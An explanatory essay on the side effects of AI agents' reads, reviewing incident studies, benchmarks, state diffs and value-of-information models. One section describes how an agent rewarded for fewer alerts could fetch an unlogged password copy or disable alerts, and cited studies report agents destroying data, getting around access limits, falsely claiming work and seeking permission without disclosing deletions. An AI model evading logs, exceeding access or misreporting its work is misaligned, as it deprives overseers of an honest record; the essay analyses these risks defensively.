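MIT CSAIL tells users to open the connection by hand before starting the agent, which can then reuse it. If a connection fails, the agent should stop and tell the user, without trying another server or another way of signing in. MIT CSAIL provides these rules as text that users can paste into the agent's project instructions.

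Reports from users suggest that this happens elsewhere too. In *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting*, a post on Cursor's forum, dreams1 described an agent that kept trying to sign in to the social network X until X limited the agent's computer for more than a day, though the account still worked on the owner's phone. The problem is also older than language models. In an undated bug report, *Lock out if password is wrong*, a developer complained that an ordinary programming tool kept connecting to Salesforce with an outdated password until the account was locked. The developer proposed that the tool not reconnect until the user changed the saved password, which is close to MIT CSAIL's rule for agents.

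### Why an agent should not try to leave fewer traces

It is reasonable to train agents to minimize most side effects, such as lost unread marks and slow queries, since a tenant who keeps their unread marks is better off however the agent preserved them. Log entries and alerts are different because people use them to find out what the agent did.

Suppose a developer gives an agent ten points for a correct answer and takes away one point for each alert. The agent needs a password that it has no permission to use. If it requests the password through the normal service, it raises three alerts and scores seven. If it finds a copy in a file whose downloads the company doesn't log, it scores ten. The second route is no safer for the company and is harder to discover. A larger penalty would only widen the gap between the two scores. The agent would also score ten if it turned off the alerts before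 requesting the password, which GuardDuty classifies as an attempt to cover one's tracks.

Training that rewards an agent for causing fewer log entries and alerts rewards avoiding notice as well as careful reading, since both lower the count. This is true even if the agent has no bad intentions. An agent should therefore disclose the log entries and alerts it expects to cause or has caused, and its developers should leave them out of the score.

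Needless alerts take up analysts' time, lock people out of their accounts and make genuine alarms easier to miss, so an agent should consider these harms. But the ways of reducing alerts differ in their effect on the record.

| Way of causing fewer needless alerts | What a reviewer can still find out |
|---|---|
| Read only what the task requires | Every logged read that took place |
| Tell the security team beforehand | Every logged read, with an explanation for the alerts |
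| Archive alerts from a trusted address automatically | The reads, although nobody may look at them |
| Spread requests out so that none seems unusual | The reads, but with nothing to draw attention to them |
| Prefer requests that the log leaves out | Only part of what the agent did |

Reading less is least vulnerable to the objection. A developer can encourage it directly by penalising unnecessary reads, whether or not they cause an alert, so the agent gains nothing by switching to an unlogged route. It also deals with decoys, because an agent that opens credentials only when its task calls for them will seldom touch a false one. The agent doesn't need to learn to recognise decoys, a skill that would be useful to an intruder.

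Telling the security team beforehand helps it recognize expected activity. If the team knows that an agent will list the company's databases on Tuesday morning with a particular account, it can match the alert to the notice within minutes. The alert still fires, and a request outside the notice still stands out. AWS also lets customers automatically archive alerts about activity from addresses they trust, but such a rule would archive the activity of an attacker who had taken over the agent at that address too.

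A notice has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since an attacker could hide among the announced reads. It should therefore name the account, hours and systems involved, and a person should approve it. The agent's report afterwards is useful but can't replace the log. *Five Primitives* criticises conventional logging because the party whose behaviour is in question writes and stores the record. An agent's report has the same fault, so the security team needs to check it against a record the agent can't edit.

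## How often reading causes harm, and how it is measured

People wrote up the outages, bills and lockouts described so far because something had gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often an ordinary read does harm. Two studies from 2026 offer a broader view by collecting and sorting many failures of coding agents.

### What the incident reports contain

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models. They began with 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which ones described a safety failure, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547, all cases of unintended harm during ordinary use. The reviewers rated each one from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical) and gave 326 of them, about 60 percent, a 4 (high) or a 5. They also recorded what the user had asked the agent to do.

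| Task the user asked for | Share of the 547 incidents | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Over 65%, together with setup | 65.1% |
| Setup and configuration | Over 65%, together with bug fixing | 68.4% |
| Documentation | 8.4% (46 incidents) | Under half |
| Optimization | 3.2% (18 incidents) | Under half |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that tasks which change state cause most of the severe incidents and that read-only tasks are comparatively safe. Their task types don't quite fit that conclusion. They give documentation and optimization as examples of work that only reads or generates text, but an agent that optimizes code normally edits it, and one that writes documentation saves files. Explaining code is closer to pure reading. The paper's counts imply 57 instances of "deception" in explanation tasks, where the agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated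 something, but these failures are not side effects of reading.

The counts also leave out how many tasks of each kind developers requested. Bug fixing and setup produced about twenty times as many reports as optimization, but if developers ask for them twenty times as often, the risk per task is the same. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate failure rates per task.

The agents' failures provide better evidence. Badertdinov and Golubev found that reading files was about a quarter of everything coding agents did, so the tasks that ended badly must have included many reads. Yet the most common failures were ignoring an instruction (221 incidents), destroying data (134) and getting around access limits (100). If ordinary reads often wrecked files or crashed machines, these trackers would probably contain many complaints about it. Most reads on a developer's computer therefore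 seem to do no serious harm.

The main exception is secrets, which leaked in 44 incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to debug a web service that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a test request, which sent them to an outside service's logs. The user also complained that reading the file had already sent the secrets to the model's provider. The provider receives the text whenever a hosted model reads a file, because the harness has to send it to the model.

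Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports about agents and file systems, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44 percent of those 207 reports, deleted them in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Restoring a backup can fix an overwritten file, but the researchers note that the exposure of a leaked credential cannot be undone.

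Their first finding is that users and agents can't reliably recognise what a tool call does to the file system, or the harm that results. In 68 percent of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed at once, but 10 percent noticed only later and 8 percent never did.

Zhong and colleagues also tested this directly. They built eleven small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Agents run two of these commands to learn something. One checked the code for mistakes and deleted source files, and the other ran the tests and then deleted the data they relied on. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini let the damage happen in both cases. Codex asked the user for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but didn't mention the deletions.

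The researchers then gave Claude Code a list of the files each command had changed and a way to undo the changes. Claude Code reversed the damage in both of these projects, and in eight of the eleven overall. This suggests that agents miss damage largely because they aren't shown it. The projects were designed as traps, so the results don't show how often real test commands delete things.

### Why small effects rarely reach an issue tracker

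A side effect appears in a tracker only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent and takes the trouble to report it:

reports = occurrences × P(notice) × P(connect to the agent) × P(report)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the step before. Suppose that in one year agents wrongly delete 100 folders and clear the unread marks in 10,000 mailboxes. If 90 percent of the folders' owners notice, 90 percent of those blame the agent and half of those report it, the tracker receives about 40 reports. If 30 percent of the mailbox owners notice, 30 percent of those suspect the agent and 1 percent of those report it, the tracker receives nine. In this invented example, deleted folders produce more than four times as many reports as cleared unread marks, even though cleared marks are a hundred times as common.

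Many effects of reading are likely to go uncounted because they appear late, are hard to trace to an agent, or are recorded outside public trackers. Higher storage charges after an agent opens old files appear on a bill weeks later. A colleague whose database update got stuck behind an agent's query may not know that an agent was running. Even programmers whose own commits failed had to investigate before they could blame a background `git status`. Security software, not a public tracker, recorded the credential reads that Sophos blocked.

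Side effects are also easy to miss when the agent appears to have succeeded. A tenant who gets a correct answer about the landlord, for example, has little reason to check anything else. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which the agent does what the user asked but causes unintended harm along the way.

Researchers' selection criteria exclude more of these reports. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because their trackers mostly contained interface bugs and problems with users' local environments. A complaint about a leftover lock file would be among these. Their reviewers also discarded bugs with no operational impact. The authors acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures and that their own filtering may miss poorly documented ones.

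In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 8 percent of users never noticed the harm. That figure is probably far too low, because people don't report harm they haven't noticed. The unnoticed cases in the study came to light because security researchers described them.

Severe harm is less likely to be undercounted, since people tend to notice an erased project. The two studies are therefore good evidence that reads rarely cause disasters when agents write code, but poor evidence about lost marks, slowed colleagues and used-up allowances. They barely cover agents that handle mail or query company databases.

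### Comparing a system before and after

A state diff compares a system's full state before and after an agent's run, so researchers can look for side effects without waiting for someone to notice them. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a test of office agents, uses this method on working copies of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It stores each copy's data in database tables and redirects the agent's requests to the copies, so the agent sends them just as it would to the real services.

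Before the run, the software takes a snapshot of every table. The agent then does its task, and the software takes a second snapshot. It matches the rows by their identifiers and lists those that the run added, deleted or changed. Finally it subtracts the changes that the task required, along with fields that vary for uninteresting reasons, such as the time of the last update:

side effects = (added + deleted + changed) − required − ignored

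Anything left over fails the task, however good the rest of the work.

For the tenant's question about the landlord, the comparison would list forty messages whose status had changed from unread to read. Answering a question requires no changes, so the software would subtract none of them and the run would fail, although the answer was right. If the tenant had asked the assistant to star the landlord's latest letter, the new star would be a required change and the software would subtract it.

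The comparison has to cover everything, because damage often occurs in places not mentioned in the task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared complete copies of a database before and after each run. On its main task, three models caused damage 20 times. The benchmark's checker recorded 18 of these cases as successes because it checked only the status field, and the agents had altered other fields, such as descriptions and closing notes. In some runs, the transcript read like a safe refusal although the agent had changed the database.

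A comparison can also miss things, so it needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers data, access rights, settings and rules about how long to keep data. Before the experiment, its software had to detect damage that the researchers deliberately put into each type of database.

Even a careful comparison of snapshots taken before and after the agent runs misses three kinds of effect. A lock that the agent held for ten minutes is gone by the second snapshot. A fee, a read receipt or an alarm may exist only in another system. Taking a snapshot is also a read, so a program that recorded the mailbox by fetching each message in the ordinary way would clear the unread marks before the agent started.

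### What the benchmarks would count

AppWorld (2024), by Trivedi and colleagues, was an early benchmark that checked for collateral changes. It gives coding agents tasks in a simulated world of apps and people. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), AppWorld's programs check both that the intended changes happened and that unintended ones did not. Many benchmarks check only for the intended changes. According to Pysklo and colleagues, τ-bench, which simulates shops and airlines, compares the database with the expected result but ignores changes to unrelated data.

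Newer benchmarks focus on collateral changes, usually by examining the agent's writes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was 38.8 percent on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails matched, and averaged 8.4 percent on the rest. The benchmark counts any write on an ambiguous request as a violation, because the agent should have asked first.

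That benchmark can't detect the effects of reads, for two reasons. Its checker examines only the successful writes in the record of the run, so an agent that cleared forty unread marks by opening messages would get a perfect score. The benchmark also gives the agent the whole initial state of the mailbox, calendar and tickets along with the request, so the agent hardly needs to look at anything and doesn't do the exploration that causes most of the trouble described here.

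Bechard and colleagues, who mostly work at the business software company ServiceNow, came closer to measuring this by counting how often agents made unrequested writes during tasks that asked only for information. Agents that typed commands in a terminal did so in 9 of 465 cases, about 2 percent, and agents limited to a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. The difference may partly reflect what the fixed tools allowed, since those agents also completed far fewer tasks overall. The count covers only write requests made by the agents, so it too leaves out changes that a read causes.

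The table applies three of the effects described in earlier sections to each method. The entries are inferences from how each method detects changes.

| Evaluation | What it examines | Cleared unread mark | Spent request allowance | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | The apps' data after the run | Only if the app stores the mark and the check covers it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Pysklo and colleagues | All tables, before and after | Yes, if the copy of the service sets the mark and the field isn't ignored | No | No |
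| *No Task Fails Every Time* | Complete database copies | Yes, if stored in the database | Only if the database stores the count | Only if the log is in the database |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Successful writes | No | No | No |
| Bechard and colleagues | Requests to write | No | No | No |

The conditions in the second row matter a good deal. Pysklo and colleagues regard notifications, analytics and caching as internal side effects, invisible to the agent and irrelevant to the evaluation. That is reasonable for judging whether an agent can do office work. But they checked their copies of the services by sending the same requests to the real ones and comparing the responses. A copy that returned the right message without recording that it had been read would pass this check, and the state diff would then show no change from the read.

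### A test that would isolate reads

A test of reads could start from tasks in which the user only asks a question, such as whether the landlord has written or which customers buy most often. These tasks require no changes, so any change needs an explanation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which a simulated user asks only questions and a judge counts every state change the user did not authorise, such as publishing a software package. It targets agents that go beyond the request, whereas a test of reads would also have to catch the side effects of reads the user wanted.

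The researchers would make several identical copies of a system, using the real mail server or database software so that reads have their usual effects. One copy would record, for each request, which locks it took, how long other programs waited, how much data it scanned, how much of the allowance remained, and what messages, log entries or alerts it produced. The agent would do the same tasks on a second copy with only a snapshot before and after, because detailed recording slows a system down and could change how the agent behaves. If the agent read about as much and left the same final state on both copies, the researchers could trust the detailed record. A third copy with no agent would show what changes anyway, such as new mail arriving, so that they could subtract it.

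Every copy would need simulated users, since a long query may do harm only when other people are using the database. For the online shop, these would be customers and a colleague who adds a column. The researchers would measure how long the customers wait with and without the agent.

Agents sometimes make changes when asked only to look, and those changes would contaminate the result. Blocking all writes would also block some side effects of reading. For example, opening a mailbox read-only stops reads from clearing unread marks. Researchers could instead record everything the agent did, then repeat only its observation actions, including test runs, on a fresh copy with no model involved. Any changes beyond those on a copy that was left alone would then come from looking. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does the reverse, replaying the writes without the reads.

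Before trusting a result that shows no side effects, the researchers should plant known effects, just as *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* planted damage. They could clear one mark, hold a lock for ten seconds and make a hundred requests, then check that the recorders detect all three. They should also move the system's clock forward after each run and compare again, because an order in a dead-letter queue may not disappear until days later. They should report log entries and alerts in the results but not count them in an agent's score.

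The test would also need many runs. If a side effect occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An effect that occurs in one run out of fifty has only about an 18 percent chance of appearing in ten runs. It would take 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate its frequency with any precision. Replaying recorded reads would avoid model fees, but it can't replace fresh runs, because an agent may explore the system differently each time.

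## Deciding whether a look is worth its cost

An agent deciding whether to make a read has to consider how much depends on the answer, as well as how often such a read does harm. A risky read can be worth making if the answer matters enough, and there may be no point in making even a harmless read if nothing depends on what it returns.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn something before making it. *The Value of Information in War*, a short post, credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing the theory in 1966. The value equals the average cost of the best choice available now minus the average cost of the best choice after learning the answer. A look is worth making if this value exceeds the cost of the look.

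Suppose one of two services has failed, and an agent has to restart the right one. It is 70 percent sure which one failed, and restarting the wrong one carries a loss of 100. If it acts on its best guess, it will be wrong 30 percent of the time, for an average loss of 30. A query that settles the question carries a loss of 5. Since the query prevents any mistake, the information is worth 30, and the agent should look. If it had been more than 95 percent sure to begin with, the average loss from guessing would have been less than 5, and it should have skipped the query.

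The query is worth less if it is unreliable. If it identifies the right service 90 percent of the time, an agent that follows it loses 10 on average to mistakes, so the query is worth 20. If it is right only 70 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the agent's own guess is just as good. Reads that can't change what the agent does next are also worth nothing. Once the tenant's assistant has found an email from the landlord, opening the other messages can't change the answer, but it still clears their unread marks.

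If the query also has a 2 percent chance of causing a lock that costs 1,500, looking costs 5 + 0.02 × 1,500 = 35 on average, which is worse than guessing. If the agent can ask a person who knows the answer, and the interruption costs 10, asking is best.

If p is the probability of the lock, the expected cost of looking is 5 + 1,500p. Looking has the lowest expected cost of the options when p is below 1 in 300, and it is worse than a blind guess when p is above 1 in 60. Between those values, the agent should ask, and should look only if nobody is available.

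The choice also depends on whose costs the agent counts. If the lock would delay another team's work, the user's only cost is the 5 for the query. An agent trained to minimise its user's costs would run the query, because asking the user has a cost of 10.

### Models in which observation has a price

An agent usually makes many decisions in a row, and something it learns now may help with several of them. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state, and the agent chooses an action that brings a reward and leads to a new state. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable version, the agent can't see the state directly, so it relies on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the system might be in. For example, it might assign 70 percent to one service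 having failed and 30 percent to another.

To put a price on looking, let the agent choose two things at each step: an ordinary control action, and whether to measure the state. With rₜ as the reward at step t, γ as a discount for later rewards, c as the price of a measurement and mₜ equal to 1 if the agent measures and 0 if it doesn't, the agent tries to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ − Σ c·mₜ]

In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) call the quantity in the brackets the costed return. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent learned about as fast as standard methods and achieved a higher costed return.

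*Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) tested the idea on simulated control tasks, including one in which the agent earns a point for each step it balances a pole on a moving cart, up to 200 steps. If each measurement deducts 0.3 points, an agent that balances the pole perfectly but measures at every step ends with 140 points. An agent that never measured could in principle keep all 200, but it would have to balance the pole without observing it. With that deduction, the trained agent learned to measure only when it needed to.

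Planning gets harder when the agent must also consider what it will and won't know later. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, simplify the problem by ignoring future uncertainty when they choose the control action. They then calculate whether a measurement is worth making, and they prove a limit on how much performance this shortcut can lose. The method doesn't choose control actions for what they might reveal, so an agent using it would see no extra benefit in restarting two services one at a time to find out which restart helped.

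All these methods assume that a measurement affects only what the agent knows. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its example is a health app that sends people messages to help with depression. To choose the messages well, the app has to ask users how they feel, but frequent surveys are a burden and can make people stop engaging later.

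In their model, the probability of the next state depends on three things:

P(next state | current state, control action, whether the agent measured)

The simpler models include no immediate penalty for measuring. Gao and colleagues use such a model, in which measuring can lower the result only through its effect on later states. They prove that measuring can still raise the best achievable result, because knowing the true state leads to better choices.

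For many of the reads that software agents make, the effect of a look depends on earlier looks. In Amazon's queue service with default settings, an agent can receive the same order ten times and cause only short delays, but its next attempt sends the order to the dead-letter queue. A fixed penalty per look can't describe this. The agent has to treat the number of earlier receipts as part of the state, because a look becomes more dangerous as the count rises.

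Gao and colleagues also explain why an agent can sometimes stop looking. If it measures only to learn which rewards its actions bring, its estimates become accurate and further measurements add little. But if it needs to know a state that changes randomly, it has to keep measuring even when it understands the system perfectly. An agent can therefore record a database's layout once, but it has to look again to see whether orders are still stuck.

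In another family of models, monitored Markov decision processes, the agent always sees the state, but a separate monitor determines whether it sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent no longer sees the rewards. The monitor has its own state, so the agent may have to take several steps before it can see rewards again. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it has to reach a button and push it.

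| Model | What may be hidden | Cost of looking | Can a look change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellinger and colleagues | The state | A known price | No |
| Krale and colleagues | The state | A known price | No |
| Monitored Markov decision processes | The reward | Set by the monitor, and possibly a gain | It can change the monitor |
| Gao and colleagues | The state and the reward | None at once, but later harm | Yes |

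Monitored processes are the closest model of side effects that nobody reports. When an agent's query blocks a colleague's database update, the colleague seldom tells the agent, so the agent assumes the query went well. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if, for example, the agent can never observe any rewards. An agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid harm it never finds out about.

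Learning from harm is also impractical on real systems, because trial and error takes many attempts and users won't let an agent repeatedly clear their unread marks while it learns not to. Developers could instead train it on copies of those systems, but this would work only if the copies reproduced the side effects of reads.

### Planners that knew what their actions would do

Before agents learned from experience, researchers wrote down what each action does and used a program called a planner to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Looking posed a problem for this approach, because an action's description has to cover both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

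*The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions* (Scherl and Levesque, 1993) presents a logical theory in which an action such as a robot's check for an object within its grasp changes only what the robot knows. This keeps the logic simple and is a reasonable idealisation for a camera. It is less accurate for the robot in the example, because a hand that feels for an object can knock it over.

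At about the same time, a group at the University of Washington built a software agent much like today's. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that worked through the command line of the Unix operating system and used email, file transfer and early directories of people. Users filled in a form, and its planner worked out which commands to run.

The designers wanted their "softbot" to weigh the effort of finding something out against the nuisance of asking the user. When told to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), it ran a command that listed every Mitchell there, and it asked the user which one only if there were several. If the user hadn't mentioned CMU, finding the right Mitchell could have meant searching the whole internet. The softbot therefore first estimated how much work its search would take, and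 if the estimate was high, it asked for the person's workplace, city or field. It was making the same comparison in 1994 as in the example of the two services.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, also proposed rules to limit the damage a software agent could do, such as a softbot that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free disk space. Under `dont-disturb`, if a condition holds at the start of the task, no step may make it false, even if the user's request then becomes impossible. The weaker rule `restore` requires only that the condition hold again at the end, and the agent may break it if the user's request requires that. Under a third rule, `min-consume`, the agent would use as little of a resource as it can, but they left this rule undeveloped because finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan.

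The first two rules can protect the tenant's mailbox. Suppose the planner must not disturb the unread status of any message, and its description of opening a message lists "marks it as read" among the effects. Before adding that step to a plan, the planner would have four options:

- If the message was already read, the rule isn't broken and the planner can go ahead.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can prevent the condition. Fetching a message sets the mark only in a mailbox opened for changes, so the planner would open it with EXAMINE.
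- If the rule accepts an alternative, the planner can arrange the alternative. Under a rule that every message must stay unread or starred, it would star the message before reading it.
- Otherwise it must drop the step and find another way, such as reading snippets.

Weld and Etzioni's example of tidying up was an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them, then compresses them again. They thought restoring things is usually easy for software because most commands have an opposite.

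The method assumes that the planner has complete and correct information at the start, that nothing else changes the system during the task, and that each action's description lists everything the action does. These assumptions seldom hold for agents now. Weld and Etzioni named the first two among the assumptions they most wanted to weaken. The third causes the most trouble for reads, because a planner can't avoid an effect missing from the description. If the description of `git status` listed only the files it reports, the planner would let it run and take a lock in the middle of a commit.

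Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe a planner that avoided repeat reads by recording when it had complete information about something. After it listed a folder, for example, it could conclude that a file was missing without looking again. They ran their softbot (a software agent) on two sets of file-handling tasks, with and without these records.

| Tasks | Records of complete knowledge | Steps carried out | Processor time |
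|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | No | 724 | 966 seconds |
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | Yes | 55 | 109 seconds |
| 14, all solvable | No | 140 | 160 seconds |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 55 | 94 seconds |

The softbot repeated 16 folder listings in a typical file search without the records and none with them. The saving was larger in the first set partly because the softbot kept looking when no answer existed. No one had to estimate the burden of a look to achieve these savings, because looking again at something unchanged provides no new information and can always be skipped. The softbot also gave its beliefs expiry times, since other people might change the files.

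In some cases an agent can look only by acting. Golden and colleagues cite the story of the lady or the tiger, in which a man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, and opening the wrong one kills him. Opening the right door is a correct plan, but no planner could guarantee finding it.

Golden's *Leap Before You Look* went further with a planner whose language distinguished effects that change the world from effects that only give the agent information about it. One action could have both. A user could also ask what was true when the task began, and the planner can't answer that with an action that changes the fact before the agent observes it. A planner with this rule would not connect to a database to find out whether it had been paused, provided that the description of connecting includes the fact that it wakes the database.

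Golden argued that agents should often act first and check afterwards, because they know too little to be sure a command will work. For example, an agent that doesn't know a safe's combination can try every one. Golden made an exception for a safe with an alarm, where it would be better to find out the combination first.

### Whether a penalty for side effects would notice a read

More recent work tries to avoid listing protected conditions by hand. Two methods subtract a general penalty from an agent's reward when the agent changes things unnecessarily.

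The first is relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the system would be in if the agent had done nothing. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline and R(x; y) a measure of how easily the agent can get from x to y, the penalty is the average over all states y of

max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

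The agent receives a penalty for states it could have reached but no longer can. Reachability can shrink with each step needed to get to a state, for example by a factor of 0.99, so that a slight detour adds a small penalty and a broken vase adds a large one.

The formula can be applied to reads if the state includes mail flags, locks and logs. The entries below are inferences from the formula.

| Effect of a read | Penalty | Harm to people |
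|---|---|---|
| Forty unread marks cleared | Tiny, since one command can set them again | The tenant loses a to-do list |
| A lock that the agent holds on a busy table | Tiny, since the agent can release it | A website may stop working |
| A one-time sign-in link used up | Large, since nothing can make that link unused again | The user asks for a new link |
| An entry in a permanent log | Large, since nothing can remove it | Usually none |

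The penalties are in almost the reverse order of the harm. Relative reachability measures whether the agent could undo an effect, not whether it will or whether it still knows which forty messages to restore. A designer would also have to leave log entries out of the state to avoid rewarding the agent for escaping notice.

The second method, attainable utility preservation, comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues. It gives the agent a set of additional goals and measures how well the agent could achieve each one after an action, compared with after doing nothing:

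Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best result the agent can expect on goal i if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent incurs a penalty for becoming much more or much less able to pursue these goals. Clearing the tenant's marks would add little to this penalty either, because the agent could set them again and still pursue almost any goal as well as before.

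Both methods measure what the agent can still do, but reads mostly affect what other people know or can do. The penalty would work better if calculated for the tenant, as Klassen and colleagues did for the person in their simulated kitchen, but then someone has to describe what the tenant wants and believes. With either method, someone still has to decide which effects matter.

### Language models given prices and budgets

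Today's agents rarely run explicit planners, so their decisions depend largely on whether the language model considers the costs it is told about.

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travel planning. Each task, such as choosing a restaurant, requires a fixed series of steps: identify the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them several times and choose one. A basic tool does one step, and a combined tool does several at once. Each basic tool had a random price between 15 and 25. Each combined tool's price was the total for its parts, randomly adjusted up or down by a small amount. The model was given all the prices and had to reach the answer as cheaply as possible.

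On five-step tasks, GPT-5 followed the cheapest route exactly in 95.5 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 in 59.8 percent and GPT-4o in 13.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o still found the correct answer in at least 90 percent of cases. GPT-5's rate fell below 75 percent on the longest tasks. When prices changed partway through without notice, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only about 35 percent of the time.

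The exact-match figures make the waste look larger than it was. Five basic tools cost about 100 in total, and on the five-step tasks GPT-4o overspent by an average of only 1.2 and GPT-5 by 0.06. Most of GPT-4o's excess came from runs with redundant calls. But the fall after a price change matters for agents, because the harm a read can do often changes during a task. A query that is harmless at 9:00 becomes dangerous once a colleague's update is waiting for it to finish.

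Some later experiments limit how much an agent may read instead of penalizing each read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could use each tool only up to a fixed number of times. The researchers then added a note after every tool result showing how many uses were spent and how many remained. They also gave the agent advice at the start on how to behave at different budget levels. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions.

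| Agent | Maximum uses per tool | Correct | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without the note | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With the note | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The agent with the note and a limit of ten was about as accurate as a plain agent with a limit of a hundred, but it used 40 percent fewer searches and cost 31 percent less. A low limit without the note also saved money. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about 50 cents per correct answer for the plain agent limited to ten, 53 cents for the one with the note and 79 cents for the plain agent limited to a hundred. Most of the saving came from the limit, and the note recovered accuracy lost to the limit.

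A visible budget can also make an agent read more. Without the note, an agent allowed a hundred uses stopped after about fourteen searches on average, because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. With the note, agents kept searching as the maximum rose and became more accurate. The note also told them to make the best use of the available resources. That advice suits web search, but an agent that sees it has 90 uses left on a busy database might try to use them up. For reads with side effects, it would be safer to show the agent the effects of each look than the number of looks it has left.

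Both studies used 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better at the arithmetic, but the design of the experiments is a greater limitation. Every price was either a number the researchers chose or a fee the agent's owner would pay. Neither experiment included a cost that fell on someone else or that the agent had to estimate, so the studies show that models can use prices they are given, but not that they can work out prices themselves.

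### Costs that nobody can see

The main objection to calculating whether a look is worthwhile is that the agent may be missing a figure that decides the answer. In the example of the two services, the answer depended almost entirely on the 2 percent chance of a lock, which a real agent doesn't know. It may not even know that locks are possible, and it can't learn the figure from experience if nobody tells it when a lock does harm. An agent that leaves this unknown harm out of its calculation treats it as zero and runs the query. The calculation will look careful, but it will be wrong whenever the harm is large enough to change the decision.

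The objection is right that the agent can't calculate the expected harm precisely, but often it doesn't need to. It only needs to know whether the chance of the lock is above or below one in 300. The chance is clearly below that for a query on a copy of the database that nobody else uses. But if the query is on the table behind a busy website and the agent doesn't know how long it will run, the agent has no grounds for thinking the chance is that low, which is reason enough not to run it.

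Defaults for each type of system can supply this rough knowledge. Someone who understands a type of system decides in advance how agents should treat it, and the agent only has to recognise the type. Agents can freely read files on a programmer's own computer, except those that hold secrets, since the incident reports contain few complaints about ordinary file reads. In a mailbox, an agent should use requests that don't change which messages are marked as read. For a message queue, it should read the monitoring figures instead of receiving messages. It should not probe a factory's network without permission from the people who run it. Such defaults will sometimes forbid a harmless read, and they fail when an agent misidentifies a system, for example by mistaking the live database for a test copy. They should therefore treat an unidentified system as a busy one.

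The agent can also try the cheapest look first. Suppose that in the example a status page costs 1 to read and settles the question 60 percent of the time. If the agent reads it and asks a person only when it doesn't help, the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, half the cost of asking straight away. More generally, a first look that costs c₁ and succeeds with probability q pays for itself if

c₁ < q·c₂

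where c₂ is the cost of whatever the agent would otherwise do. Lists, dates, sizes and summaries are good candidates, since they tend to be quick and seldom touch the contents. They aren't always harmless, as the KEYS command in Redis shows. An agent that works through a dozen cheap looks that each have little chance of success will also spend more than it saves.

The last reply is to ask a person. The figure of 10 assumed that the person knows which service has failed. If they are right 95 percent of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to 15, which is still better than guessing. But someone who receives fifty questions a day will start to approve them without reading, so their answers will be less reliable than the agent assumes. Etzioni and Weld's softbot limited its questions by asking only when its own search would have used a lot of resources or had found more than one match.

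An agent asking for permission must also mention the danger. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked for permission without mentioning the deletions, so the user learned nothing about the risk. "May I query the orders table?" has the same weakness. If the agent asks "May I run a query that could take ten minutes on the live orders table?", the owner may remember that a colleague plans an update at two minutes past nine.

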